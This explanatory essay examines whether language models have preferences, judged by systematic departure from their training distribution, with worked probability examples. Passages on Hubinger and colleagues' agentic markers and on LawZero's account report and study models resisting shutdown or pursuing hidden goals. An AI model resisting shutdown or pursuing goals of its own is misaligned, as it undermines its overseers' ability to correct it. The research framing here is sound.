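# Departure from the training distribution as a test of whether a language model has preferences

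## Language models, training data and the word "preference"

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next in a passage. It can produce a letter, a proof or a page of code by repeatedly picking the next piece at random according to those probabilities. Developers first fit the model to a very large body of existing writing. Most then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions.

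Whether a system made this way can have preferences is disputed, and one proposed test uses only the model's probabilities. A *base model*, trained only to predict text, should give each continuation the probability that its training text implies. If a model reliably gives some theme, phrase or kind of answer a higher probability than that, it counts as having a preference for it under this test, the *departure criterion*. The test depends on a fact about prediction training that a short calculation can show, and on the word "preference", which economists and philosophers use in several ways.

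### Predicting the next token

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which is split into D, EEP, SEE and K. For any sequence of tokens, the model outputs a conditional probability for each possible next token, meaning the probability of that token given everything before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Multiplying the conditional probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, so a next-token predictor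 also defines a probability distribution over complete texts.

A language model continues the text in its prompt. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats this as conditioning in the statistical sense, where the output is a prediction of what would follow if the prompt had appeared in the training data. The paper adds that the model is predicting the output of a data-collection procedure, which includes the world, what people post about it, and how someone scraped and filtered the posts. The predicted text can therefore differ from the facts. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites work in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow, a habit that a perfect predictor of text would reproduce.

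Training makes a very large number of small corrections to the model. The training program shows the model a stretch of real text and computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the example above, the penalty is 0.82 if the next word was "all" and 2.53 if it was "that" (with natural logarithms, used throughout). The average penalty over the data is the *cross-entropy loss*. After each batch of text, the program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

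### Why the loss is lowest at the data's own frequencies

Suppose the training text contains the words "the coin landed on" many times, and "heads" follows in 70 percent of cases and "tails" in 30 percent. Let q be the probability that a model gives to "heads". Its average loss in this context is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

| Probability given to "heads" | Average loss | Excess over the minimum |
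|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.778 |
| 1.00 | infinite | infinite |

Setting the slope of L to zero gives 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), and so q = 0.7. Raising q from 0.7 to 0.9 would lower the loss a little each time "heads" appears but raise it much more each time "tails" does, so the average loss would go up. Statisticians call a penalty a *proper scoring rule* if its average is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities, and the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) lists the logarithmic penalty among the strictly proper rules. It also notes that the loss becomes infinite if an outcome to which the model gave zero probability appears even once, as in the last row of the table.

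The last column of the table is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one distribution lies from another. Each outcome has a log-ratio, which is the logarithm of its probability in the first distribution divided by its probability in the second. The divergence is the average of these log-ratios, weighted by the first distribution. With 70/30 in the data and 90/10 in the model, the log-ratios are −0.251 for "heads" and 1.099 for "tails", and the weighted average is 0.154. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The order of the distributions matters, and swapping them here gives 0.116.

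Cross-entropy loss equals the KL divergence of the model from the data plus a constant, here 0.611, that does not depend on the model. Lowering the loss therefore pulls the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the data, as *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) points out. The departure criterion starts from this fact.

Kalai and colleagues offer a simple reason to expect training to reach that point, at least roughly. We can take the model that gives "heads" 0.9, multiply the weight of "heads" by some factor, and rescale so that the two probabilities again add up to one. As the factor moves away from 1, the loss changes at a rate equal to the size of the error, 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. While the error remains, a crude correction of this kind would lower the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. The argument assumes a model flexible enough to make such corrections,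 which large networks presumably are. But it supports only a match between the total probability a model gives to a group of outputs and that group's total share of the data. A useless model that gave every possible text the same probability would also pass Kalai and colleagues' check.

The argument establishes a form of *calibration*, the match between the probabilities someone assigns and the frequencies that follow. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she gave a 30 percent chance of rain. She could achieve this by forecasting 30 percent every day in a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, so calibration is weaker than knowing the right probability for each case. To measure calibration in a language model, Xie and colleagues sort its answers by confidence into ten groups of equal size, then average the gap between confidence and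 accuracy across the groups. If a model is 90 percent confident in each of a hundred answers and gets 70 right, the gap is 0.20. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average over seven sets of questions was 0.163, and further training with cross-entropy loss reduced it to 0.034.

The calculation has two limits. First, most long prompts occur nowhere in the training text, so the model has no frequency to copy and must generalize from similar passages. "The probability the data imply" therefore depends partly on how one thinks the model should generalize. Second, the calculation shows where the loss is lowest, but not what kind of mechanism a trained network contains. Hubinger and colleagues favor the view that large models are predictors of the world, but their list of candidates also includes a loose collection of heuristics and an agent that minimizes its own loss.

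### The later stages of training

A base model is awkward to talk to. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted one of Meta's base models, Llama 3.1 405B, with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Further training produces a *fine-tuned model*, and Lambert divides the training into three kinds.

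In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers collect examples of instructions with good responses and continue training the model on them. The loss is still cross-entropy, so the model is still trained to match a distribution, but it is a new one. As Wagner and Abend observe, people assembled these examples to contain only helpful responses, and the frequencies in them need not resemble those in the original text.

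In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. *Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks* replaces the reward model with a program that tests whether an answer is right. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current example. Mellum 2's developers chose this method because every prompt in their collection had an unambiguous automatic check, so they could avoid the noise of a trained reward model.

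These reinforcement stages have a reward but no data distribution to match, so the model is not rewarded for giving an answer as often as it appears in some body of text. Suppose the model must guess the next toss of the coin and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess. If it guesses "heads" 70 percent of the time, matching the text, it is right 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If it always guesses "heads", it is right 70 percent of the time. Always guessing "heads" is therefore the best policy under this reward, although it would have infinite loss under the base model's loss function.

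In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) prove the general result that a model that maximizes only reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on the few that tie for highest, even if the reward captures human judgment perfectly. Developers commonly guard against this by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the model and its starting point. With the penalty, the optimal probability of each text is its original probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

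In the earlier 70/30 case, suppose "tails" earns a reward of 1 and "heads" earns nothing. With β = 1, the probability of "tails" rises from 30 percent to 54 percent. With β = 0.5 it reaches 76 percent, and with β = 0.1 "tails" is almost certain. So a penalized reinforcement stage does have a target distribution, but the developers create it by choosing the reward and β, and nobody could have found it by counting words in the training data.

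A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, trains on the human comparisons without a separate reward model. It resembles supervised training more closely because it also maximizes a likelihood, but that likelihood concerns which of two answers a rater picked. Xie and colleagues stress that the calculation uses only the relative gain of one answer over the other, so nothing ties either answer's probability to how often it occurs. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts calibration for models trained with cross-entropy. It gives no reason to expect calibration after the reinforcement methods or direct preference optimization, although it does not rule it out.

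Anyone applying the departure criterion would look for departures in reinforcement learning, including mode collapse, in which a model's answers narrow to a few stock ones. But "departure from the training distribution" no longer has an obvious meaning at this stage, so they would also have to choose which distribution to compare the model with.

### Three things "preference" can mean

Lambert calls the second kind of further training "preference fine-tuning". The preferences in that phrase belong to the human raters. Whether the model acquires any of its own depends on what "preference" means.

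The philosopher Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes everyday uses of the word "prefer". A waiter who asks Jill whether she would prefer soup or salad wants to know which she will choose, so a preference in this sense is a disposition to choose. When a politician prefers one policy to another, her preference is a judgment that the policy is better, and this judgment is a state that explains how she votes. When Hausman says that his dog prefers ground beef to dry food, he means that the dog feels more enjoyment eating it.

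The departure criterion concerns the disposition to choose, and even this notion has to be loosened somewhat to apply to language models. Jill knows that she faces a choice when she picks the soup, but a language model writing a story isn't given a set of options. It produces one thing or another at some rate. The criterion also compares that rate with an expected one. By this standard, a model that writes "heads" 70 percent of the time, after text in which coins land on heads 70 percent of the time, has no preference for heads.

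Hausman describes another use of "prefer" that may fit better than any of these. A hiring rule "prefers" certain applicants when it gives them a better chance of getting the job, even if nobody applying the rule likes them more or thinks them superior. Raising an output's probability favors it in the same way, and calling that a preference in a stronger sense requires an argument.

Some people who use the criterion mean "preference" in the stronger sense and take a departure as evidence of a state inside the model that explains its choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists once derived preference from a mental state, pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto gave that up because nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone.

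A choice reflects beliefs as well as preferences, which is a problem for Samuelson's proposal. In *Preferences*, Guala imagines two men who both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, while Tony would rather eat at Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed tonight. They make the same choice despite having opposite preferences. Guala concludes that a choice is evidence of a preference, and that the preference itself is a disposition that depends on belief and can arise from quite different inner workings. Similarly, two language models might favor the same answer to the same degree, one because its training rewarded that answer and the other because it had learned from its data that the answer was probably correct.

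Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could have a preference in the explanatory sense. Mentalists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, hold that preferences are states of mind, which people have and machines lack, even if a machine's behavior looks like orderly choice. Functionalists identify a preference by its role in producing behavior, and count it as real if the best theory of that behavior must include it. For functionalists, a measured departure from the training distribution could be initial evidence of a preference, provided that a preference explains it better than the alternatives do. A count of how often a model produces something has no direct bearing on whether the model enjoys it.

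## The criterion and the argument for it

Suppose that 5 percent of the stories in a model's training text take place at sea, and that the model sets 15 percent of its own stories there. The 5 percent comes from the *reference distribution*, which for a base model is the distribution its training text implies. The log-ratio of the two shares is ln(0.15/0.05), or 1.10. One such number could result from the particular prompt, so the departure criterion requires a *systematic departure*, meaning that the log-ratio keeps its sign across repeated samples, different wordings of the request and different contexts. If it does, the model counts as having a preference for sea stories.

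The argument for the criterion has four premises, and each faces an objection.

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| The training data fix what a pure predictor outputs. | For most prompts the data support more than one distribution, and later training changes the target. |
| A preference of the model's own changes the probability of some output. | A model that imitates goal-directed people or players can pursue goals while matching the data. |
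| A preference pushes outputs steadily in one direction, while errors in learning scatter. | Imperfect learning also produces steady errors, so every real model would count as having preferences. |
| Causes other than a preference seldom produce a steady push. | Habits left over from training produce one too. |

The words "of the model's own" exclude preferences that belong to a character in the text. When a base model continues a miser's letter, the result shows the miser's love of money, but a perfect predictor with no preferences would produce the same letter.

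If the data fix a pure predictor's outputs, and a preference must change some output, then a model with a preference of its own will depart from the data somewhere. But a departure is not enough to infer a preference, just as a rash is not enough to diagnose measles, because something else could have caused it. The inference also requires that errors scatter and that other causes are rare. These claims are much less secure because they concern how real networks learn, which the calculation about the loss does not settle.

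### A forum exchange in 2023

An early statement of the idea is a comment on *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a paper in which Hubinger and colleagues treat language models as predictors. The paper's appendix lists "markers of agentic behavior", which are questions for a model that has not been trained on such questions. Some are about whether the model wants money, whether it wants to be larger, or what it would do if humans wanted to shut it down. Others involve a trade, such as an unhelpful answer now in return for much more helpfulness later. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to learn whether reinforcement learning from human feedback turns a predictor into an agent, in which case scores would be higher after the training.

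They acknowledged that a prompt that leads a predictor to continue an ambitious person's words will also raise the scores. They suggested asking people the same questions, since a model that scores well above humans is probably not just predicting a human. But it might still be predicting something more agentic than a human.

When the paper appeared on a research forum, a commenter objected to all the markers. The commenter argued that predicting what an agent would say is different from being an agent, and that a good predictor of human text ought to produce sentences like "I want money." If a language model were secretly an agent, the commenter argued, it would deviate from prediction in ways that systematically steered toward some goal.

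The authors largely agreed. They replied that the markers mostly do not test whether a model is a predictor. If it is one, the markers test how agentic the predicted character is. The authors considered this extremely important because they wanted to avoid models that simulate malign agents. They defended one use of the markers as a test of the model itself, comparing scores between training methods.

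Suppose 80 percent of people say yes when asked whether they want money. A model that answers yes 80 percent of the time gives information about people. If it answers yes 99 percent of the time, however the question is worded, it meets the departure criterion. The commenter would probably still not be satisfied, because answering yes does not bring the model any money. The commenter asked for deviations that move the world toward an identifiable goal, whereas the criterion requires only that the deviations have a direction in the text. This makes the criterion far easier to apply, but a positive result is weaker evidence that the model has preferences.

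### Why prediction training should remove a preference

*FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* (2023), by the pseudonymous forum writer porby, explains more fully why a predictor should have no such preferences. It calls a system *goal agnostic* if it meets two conditions. The first is that the system has no unconditional preferences about the outside world, so if we describe it as maximizing a utility function, the function that fits best assigns value only to giving certain outputs for certain inputs. As porby concedes, a function of that kind can describe any agent, so the condition depends on whether a function about the world would also fit. The second is that a random sample of the system's behavior has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimizer that resists correction. By "negligible" porby means something like the chance of guessing a block of text from its cryptographic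 hash.

To explain "unconditional", porby imagines a machine with a switch. In one position the machine does nothing, and in the other it works toward the worst outcomes it can find. It has no preference about the world that holds in both positions, so it meets the first condition. Porby adds the second condition because this machine is still plainly unsafe. A language model's prompt works like a switch with an enormous number of positions.

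According to porby, training should produce conditional preferences because prediction requires them. The example is a predictor trained on the games of one chess player and one antichess player. In antichess, a player wins by losing all her pieces. Training corrects the predictor if it predicts antichess moves in an ordinary chess game, but reinforces the same predictions in an antichess game, where they are accurate.

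Suppose, for illustration, that when they could give away their queen, the chess player does so 1 percent of the time and the antichess player 60 percent. A predictor that ignored which game was being played could do no better than predict the average, 30.5 percent, for an average loss of 0.615. A predictor that used the correct percentage for each game would have an average loss of 0.365. Any preference for giving away queens that carried over from antichess into chess would increase the loss, and each correction to it would reduce the loss.

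As the training data expands to also include go players, strong and weak players of every game, all other human writing and the output of computer programs, fewer preferences would help the predictor everywhere, and porby concludes that practically none remain. The departure criterion tests for a push in the same direction across many contexts, but training on varied text penalizes such a push in every context where the data do not support it.

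A harder case is a model that has a preference for predicting well, because it might make an early prediction slightly worse to make later ones easier. As porby points out, the model could do this only by biasing its earlier output, which would immediately raise the loss with no compensating signal from later in the text.

The coin text from the loss calculation, where "heads" follows 70 percent of the time, shows why. Suppose ten more words follow each toss, and they are easy to predict after "heads" and hard to predict after "tails". In prediction training, the next token comes from the recorded text, regardless of what the model predicted. If the model raises its probability for "heads" to 90 percent, "tails" still appears 30 percent of the time, followed by the hard words. The change increases the average loss by 0.154 and doesn't make the later words any easier to predict.

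Reinforcement learning can reverse this. Suppose the model's own outputs become part of the text, and it receives one point for each of the ten later words it predicts correctly. If it gets all ten right after "heads" and five after "tails", then always writing "heads" earns 10 points, while writing it 70 percent of the time earns 8.5 on average. Training then rewards the model for biasing an early output in a way that makes later words easier to predict.

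The argument for goal agnosticism has gaps, several of which porby names. It covers only contexts that resemble the training text, and nothing constrains the outputs in contexts far from it. It does not apply to a predictor trained on a single person, because the predictor would reproduce that person's goals. Some predictions also affect what they predict. If a model has to predict its own next answer, many answers would prove correct, and the data may not determine which one it gives. In eight runs of a self-referential prompt on ChatGPT, porby got "mirror" three times, "consistency" twice, and "reflection", "convergence" and "unity" once each, so the prompt evidently narrowed the answers without determining a single one. Finally, porby offers no proof that present or future models are goal agnostic, but says that evidence against it would be very surprising.

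In 2023, porby thought that the fine-tuning behind ChatGPT had made the model diverge only slightly from the ideal predictor. The helpful character might have acquired values that no longer had to be prompted. porby worried more about heavy reinforcement learning with rare, delayed rewards, because a model trained that way could learn any of many possible goals.

*Goals Without Authors*, by LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI designs, is more pessimistic. Citing a 2024 paper by Margaret Li and colleagues, it describes reinforcement learning as pushing models away from the full distribution of human text and toward acting as agents, which fits the criterion well. But it also traces goals to the first stage of training. It suggests that models which resist being shut down have picked this up from human writing, since people generally do not want to die. If a model resists shutdown at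 the rate its training text supports, it has not departed from the training distribution, and the criterion would not count the resistance as the model's own preference, however much trouble it caused.

### Optimization as distance from a default

The idea of comparing what happened with what would have happened anyway predates language models. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, used it to measure how strongly a process steers toward outcomes that rank high in a preference ordering. He takes the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved. The optimization power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of that share's reciprocal. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such proposals, gives the example of a process that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is 1/4 and the optimization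 power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

Counting outcomes in this way treats them all as equally likely, so the review also considers a default distribution, such as the probabilities of the outcomes if nobody acts. If the two best outcomes have a combined default probability of 1/16, reaching the second best amounts to 4 bits, compared with 1 bit if their combined probability is 1/2. For someone who ranks sea stories above all others, getting one when the default probability is 5 percent amounts to log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. After a prompt about a sailor, the default probability would be higher and the number of bits lower.

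The default distribution here has the same role as the reference distribution in the departure criterion, and is just as hard to choose. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* compared getting a taco in Berkeley with getting one in a desert, and called finding the right default "the entire problem".

Yudkowsky's measure needs a ranking of outcomes to start with, whereas someone using the departure criterion infers the preference from the outputs. Yudkowsky discusses a risk of inferring preferences this way. If thirty coin flips give a random-looking string, one can always claim that a mind wanted exactly that string, and the result would then count as 30 bits of optimization. To guard against this, he requires that a statement of what the mind wants, and how powerful it is, shorten the description of later observations by more than the length of the statement. Requiring a departure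 to persist in fresh samples and new contexts gives some of the same protection.

He adds the condition that there must be no better description that avoids talk of optimization. If a coin always lands heads, we gain nothing by saying that it wants to land heads. But a test based only on steady departures from 50/50 would count the coin as having a preference.

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimization by robustness rather than improbability. An *optimizing system* tends to move from a wide range of starting points toward a small set of target states, despite disturbances along the way. One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. A satellite does not qualify, because it does not return to its original orbit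 after someone nudges it. Nor does a bottle cap, which keeps water molecules inside a bottle but does not bring back any that escape.

Flint's definition suggests a stricter test for language models. A researcher could interrupt a story, move it inland and see whether the model brings it back to the sea. But robustness does not establish a preference either, at least in any ordinary sense. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley meets Flint's definition. He accepts this and places the ball at the weak end of a scale. A ball with a robot that lifts it over barriers ranks higher, because together they can overcome more kinds of disturbance.

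### Matching and choosing

The 2023 forum exchange also mentioned an earlier finding about image classifiers. In *Distributional Generalization* (2020), Nakkiran and Bansal trained a network on 50,000 small photographs to tell animals from objects, after randomly relabeling 30 percent of the cats as objects. They continued training until the network reproduced every training label, including the false ones. On new photographs, it labeled roughly 30 percent of cats as objects but mostly labeled other animals correctly, although no training label had identified which animals were cats.

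The network behaved as if it were sampling from the distribution of labels. If the aim is to agree with labels drawn by the same noisy process, this is a poor strategy, just as matching the frequencies was a poor way to guess the next coin toss. The network would do better by always choosing the most common label, which here means calling every cat an animal.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrated the result on the forum with a simpler case, in which 60 percent of examples have label A, 40 percent have label B, and the pictures are noise that carries no information. Always answering A would be right most often, but in their account large networks answer A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. Two published experiments come close to this case. In the first, Nakkiran and Bansal varied the rate of false labels for a single class. The error rate on new pictures rose roughly in step with it,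 whereas the best strategy would have switched abruptly from never making the error to always making it. In the second, they gave ten classes unequal shares, from about 2 percent of the pictures to about 18 percent. Several kinds of classifier produced labels in roughly those shares, even some that misclassified 41 percent of the pictures.

Nakkiran and Bansal's result seems to support the departure criterion. If networks match the frequencies in their data even when choosing one answer would score better, then matching looks like the normal result of training, and a network that settles on one answer needs explaining. But the commenter on the forum asked why anyone needed this result, since the loss already rewards a language model for calibrated probabilities. The objection seems right for base models, and the calculation with the coin text is the better argument. Nakkiran and Bansal studied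 the single label that a classifier outputs, not its probabilities, and they found the same matching in decision trees and other methods that do not use such a loss. Their finding is more relevant to the history of the idea than to the argument for it.

Their exceptions to matching are more useful. When many classifiers vote and the most common answer wins, the group's answers no longer match the training distribution. If 101 networks each answer A 60 percent of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them will answer A about 98 percent of the time. This departure from 60/40 is steady and in one direction, but it comes entirely from counting votes, so we don't need to suppose that the group has acquired a preference for A.

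### Definition or evidence

The link between departures and preferences can be read in two ways. On the stronger reading, having a preference consists in departing systematically from the training distribution. This resembles Samuelson's proposal to define preference by choice, and it has the same advantage, since people can measure a log-ratio without looking inside the model. A drawback is that the always-heads coin and the 101 voting networks also have preferences on this reading. Preferences also can't explain the departures, so "The model writes about the sea because it prefers the sea" would only restate the measurement.

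On the weaker reading, a preference is a state or disposition that helps explain the outputs, and a departure is evidence for it. The more often departures occur without a preference, the weaker that evidence is. Suppose we start with a 10 percent chance that a model has a certain preference, and that models with the preference show a departure 90 percent of the time. If models without it show the same departure 5 percent of the time, observing one raises the chance to 67 percent. If they show it 60 percent of the time, because training often produces such departures, the chance rises only to 14 percent. In that second case, finding no departure would lower the chance from 10 percent to just under 3 percent.

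The weaker reading makes it easier to see how the objections affect the criterion. Goals that produce no departure lower the 90 percent rate of departure among models with a preference. Consistent errors and habits raise the rate among models without one. Neither objection refutes the criterion, but together they could make a departure very weak evidence of a preference.

The size of a departure also matters, and even a small one can be informative. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined a case in which any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance produces one that good only once in 1,024 attempts. Similarly, a model that strongly preferred the sea and was free to choose the setting would presumably place far more than 15 percent of its stories there. A side effect of training might better explain a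 small, steady excess.

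## Which distribution counts as the baseline

Someone who compares a model's rate of sea stories, 15 percent, with an expected 5 percent has to decide which stories to calculate the expected rate from. They could use all the stories in the training text, or only those that follow a request like the one the model received. If developers later trained the model on stories they chose, those might count too. Each choice gives a different baseline distribution, and a model can depart from one while matching another. Ecologists who study animals' habitat preferences face a similar problem in deciding which habitats were available to the animal.

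### Five candidates

The simplest baseline is the *raw corpus frequency*, the share of some content in the whole body of training text. Measuring it requires access to that text, which few developers publish. It also ignores the prompt. A perfect predictor continuing a sailor's diary would write about the sea far more often than the corpus average, so a gap between a model's outputs and the raw frequency is little evidence of a preference. Raw frequency is more useful for tracing where a habit came from, for instance if the name a model most often gives characters is also the most common name in the corpus.

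The *true conditional distribution* gives the probability of each continuation of a prompt under the process that produced the training text. A perfect predictor would output these probabilities, so the argument for the departure criterion strictly requires this baseline. But nobody can observe it for the many prompts that never appear in the text. Wagner and Abend add that assuming one persistent distribution behind the text is probably an oversimplification, since language keeps changing.

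The usual substitute is the base model's probabilities. A researcher can get them for any prompt, and the difference from the fine-tuned model's probabilities shows what later training changed. This baseline cannot reveal a preference that the base model already has, because a model cannot depart from its own probabilities. Outsiders can make the comparison only if the developer releases the base model, and for many commercial assistants the developer has not. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, worked independently with small models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5 families, which outsiders can obtain both before and after fine-tuning.

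The *combined training data* consist of the original text and the fine-tuning examples. Researchers with access to both can use this baseline to check whether a model does something that none of its training examples support. For reinforcement learning, the nearest equivalent is the target distribution that Korbak and colleagues derived. Hubinger and colleagues point out that mode collapse is a departure even from this target, because a model that matched the target would not keep giving only one of several equally good answers.

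Finally, some requests specify a distribution. A fair coin should land on heads half the time, and a random number from 1 to 10 should be 7 in a tenth of cases. An outsider can check a model against this *task distribution* using only repeated samples. However, most requests specify no distribution, and even when one does, a departure may simply come from the training text. Wagner and Abend cite work in which models favored heads even when the prompt described the coin as fair, because "heads" is the more common word in the training data.

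### Three readings of a probability

Wagner and Abend argue that what a language model's probabilities represent depends on how the model is used. In *distribution estimation*, the model should give each continuation its frequency in the source text. In *response prediction*, it should put all its probability on the best answer to a question. In *target distribution estimation*, it should give the probabilities of events in the world, which may differ from how often people write about them.

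Suppose a bent coin lands on heads 60 percent of the time, but writers mention heads more readily, so "heads" makes up 70 percent of written reports. A model continuing such a report should output "heads" 70 percent of the time. If a user asks it to guess the next toss, it should always answer "heads". If the user asks for the chance of heads, it should answer 60 percent. A model that outputs "heads" 85 percent of the time departs toward heads if the baseline is the reports or the coin, but away from heads if the baseline is the best guessing strategy.

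Wagner and Abend argue that several published studies confuse these readings. One compared the probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" with its probability when the prompt quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to come next. The study treated a difference between the two as a flaw in the model, but Wagner and Abend think they should differ. If "are" follows those words in 80 percent of cases, the model should give it a probability of 80 percent when continuing the text and 100 percent when answering the question.

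The paper concludes from this that the narrow set of answers seen in mode collapse may match the training data when the prompt is a question, because the training text that resembles such a prompt was mostly written by people trying to give the right answer. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not measure how much of any model's narrowing it explains. It does establish that a researcher should compare answers with answers, since a fine-tuned model's replies to a question may look like a large departure from the base model's free continuations when much of the difference comes from the question format.

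### A model trained on cheerful stories

A hypothetical example shows how much the baselines can differ. A base model's training text contains a million stories, and 20 percent of them are cheerful. Only 100 of the stories follow a direct request such as "Write a story about a dog", and 30 of those are cheerful. For simplicity, we treat 30 percent as the true conditional probability of a cheerful story after such a request. The base model is slightly off and responds to these requests with a cheerful story 33 percent of the time.

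A developer then fine-tunes it on 10,000 requests and stories, 95 percent of them cheerful. Afterwards, 94 percent of its stories are cheerful.

| Baseline | Expected share of cheerful stories | Does 94 percent depart from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw corpus frequency | 20% | Yes |
| True conditional distribution in the original text | 30% | Yes |
| Base model | 33% | Yes |
| Combined data, for requests of this kind | 94% | No |
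| Task distribution | None, as the request leaves the mood open | No answer |

The figure of 9,530 cheerful stories out of 10,100 for the combined data counts only stories that follow a request. If we pool the fine-tuning examples with all million stories in the original text, the expected share of cheerful stories is about 21 percent, and the model departs from the combined data too. Its behavior matches the combined data only if we treat a request and its reply as a separate context, which seems reasonable because people use the model that way.

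The fine-tuned model, then, has a preference for cheerful stories if the baseline is the base model, but not if the baseline is everything it learned from, because by that standard it is still predicting well. Both descriptions are accurate. The disagreement is over whether a tendency that someone deliberately trained into a model can be the model's own. People acquire many of their preferences through upbringing, so the fact that a tendency came from training can't by itself show that it isn't a preference. But if coming from training never counts against a tendency being a preference, every successful round of fine-tuning produces preferences by definition.

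### Fine-tuning as conditioning

A third description of the cheerful model is that fine-tuning only gave it information about who is speaking. Under the *conditioning hypothesis*, a fine-tuned model is still a predictor, and its outputs are the base model's predictions given that a certain kind of speaker wrote the text. Hubinger and colleagues state the hypothesis for reinforcement learning from human feedback and call it plausible but uncertain. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a general version in which each training example is evidence about the speaker and shifts probability toward the kinds of speaker who would have produced it.

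In the cheerful case, for example, suppose the base model's predictions amount to a mixture of two kinds of writer. A fifth are sunny writers, whose stories are cheerful 95 percent of the time, and the rest write cheerful stories 17.5 percent of the time. Together they produce the base model's 33 percent cheerful stories. After one cheerful story, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a sunny writer from 20 to 58 percent. After three, that probability is 98 percent, and the expected share of cheerful stories is 93 percent. The share rises only because the earlier stories are evidence about the author, and the calculation doesn't include a preference for cheerfulness.

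Conditioning still changes the probabilities, so numerically it is a departure from the base model. But a prompt changes them too. The miser's letter, for example, shifts a base model's output toward money without giving the model a love of money. Fine-tuning differs from prompting because its effect lasts when the prompt changes. That persistence is part of the departure criterion, but a lasting assumption about the speaker would also produce it.

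The formula of Korbak and colleagues multiplies base probabilities by exp(reward/β). If we choose the reward after seeing the fine-tuned model, we can set it to β times the logarithm of the ratio between the fine-tuned and base probabilities. The formula then reproduces any fine-tuned model exactly, as long as the base model gives some probability to every text the fine-tuned model produces. So the hypothesis that a model is a reweighted base model can be tested only if we can describe the condition briefly and without looking at the outputs first.

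A strict yes-or-no condition is easier to test. If training only removes stories that aren't cheerful, the remaining ones keep their relative probabilities. A base model that sets cheerful dog stories on farms twice as often as on beaches should still do so after training. If the fine-tuned model sets them on farms twelve times as often as on beaches, the cheerfulness filter can't explain the change. A condition on the speaker allows more change, since cheerful writers might happen to like farms, but a researcher can check this by prompting the base model with a cheerful writer as the author.

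Hubinger and colleagues also describe two ways the hypothesis could fail. A base model needs machinery for predicting people who pursue goals, and reinforcement learning might connect that machinery directly to the model's outputs, bypassing the prediction. Or training might favor a simple goal because it is less complicated than a detailed description of the right speaker. Either change could happen without showing in the outputs on which the developers trained the model.

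### What a prompt can reproduce

If fine-tuning amounts to conditioning, a suitable prompt should often get the same behavior from the base model. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tried this with two older model families, Llama 2 and Mistral. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of Llama 2's base model on controversial questions at 2.2 out of 5. A fixed prompt containing three sample questions with human-written answers raised the score to 4.0, compared with 4.8 for the fine-tuned version. With better-chosen examples and hints about the content of each answer, the base models' answers became as similar to the fine-tuned models' answers as those were to one another.

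This is good evidence that the base models could already produce such answers. But the hints contained part of what the base models had to reproduce. The departure criterion depends on how often a model gives each answer, and similar wording does not show that a base model would give each one as often as the tuned model does.

Token-by-token comparisons also suggest that fine-tuning leaves much of the base model's behavior unchanged. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced a method that checks how the base model ranks the fine-tuned model's top token at each position. A position counts as shifted if that token ranks below third. According to *Nudging* (2024), that earlier work found large shifts at only a small set of positions. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same method to reasoning and mathematics. After supervised fine-tuning, the top token stayed the same at 78.9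 percent of positions, and 5.5 percent of positions shifted. Reinforcement learning changed less.

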